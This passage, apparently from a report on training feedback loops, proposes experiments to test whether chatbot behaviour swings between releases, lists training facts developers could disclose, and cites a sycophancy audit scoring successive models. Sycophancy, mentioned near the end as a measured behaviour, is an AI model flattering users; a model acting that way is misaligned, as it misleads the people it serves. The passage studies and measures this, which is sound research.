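With only on-policy data, a deviation of one percentage point should grow to ten points in about nine rounds. With a quarter on-policy data, it should fade. Thirty rounds would show this difference clearly, but they wouldn't distinguish the result with 50% on-policy data from perfect stability. Each setting needs several runs with different seeds, because chance in training could skew a single run.

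The actual β may differ from the one researchers set, since a network can't follow the update rule exactly. They can check this by running one round on two equally common styles, where the program prefers one 70% of the time. If the update works as intended, that style's share should rise from 50% to 83%.

The experiment also needs a version in which the program ranks the styles consistently. If repeated swings still occurred, something other than cyclic preferences would be causing them. The researchers could then replace the program's choices with those of real people. If the swings occurred with the program but not with people, that would mean cyclic preferences can cause swings but these people's preferences don't.

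Researchers could use the same models to test the tracker. One team would hand over every third version as a "release", and another would try to work out the cause from the answers alone. If the second team couldn't recognize a cycle that the first built on purpose, nobody should trust a similar diagnosis of ChatGPT.

### What only developers can disclose

Some of the necessary facts can't be measured from outside. Developers would have to disclose:

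- the date of every change to weights, system prompts, routing and default settings, and which users received it
- how many rounds of collecting comparisons and training took place between releases
- what share of the compared answers came from the current model, which model served as the reference, and how strongly training penalized moving away from it
- the complaint or test result behind each change in behavior, and how large a change the company intended
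- results of A/B tests, including those for candidates it rejected
- how much each behavior varies when the company repeats the same training with a different seed

The first item would show which reversals coincide with a known decision or fault. Outsiders could use the details of training to calculate whether a loop could oscillate at all. Comparing the intended size of a fix with the measured change would give the gain directly, without inferring it from a handful of releases. The variation between seeds would show how large a reversal could be by chance alone.

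Companies have been reluctant to answer such questions. When Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes in 2025, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, while Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details. Some of the information, particularly the training settings, may be commercially sensitive. Dates and test scores are less so, and companies already publish some of them.

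Anthropic, for example, could turn its sycophancy audit into a series. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), Anthropic ran about 4,000 automated investigations on each of two successive models and scored them from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Opus 5 averaged 1.77 and Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60. Anthropic reported no margin of error, but if individual scores had a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of the difference would be only 0.02. Running the same audit on Opus 4.7 would add the third release needed to look for a reversal.
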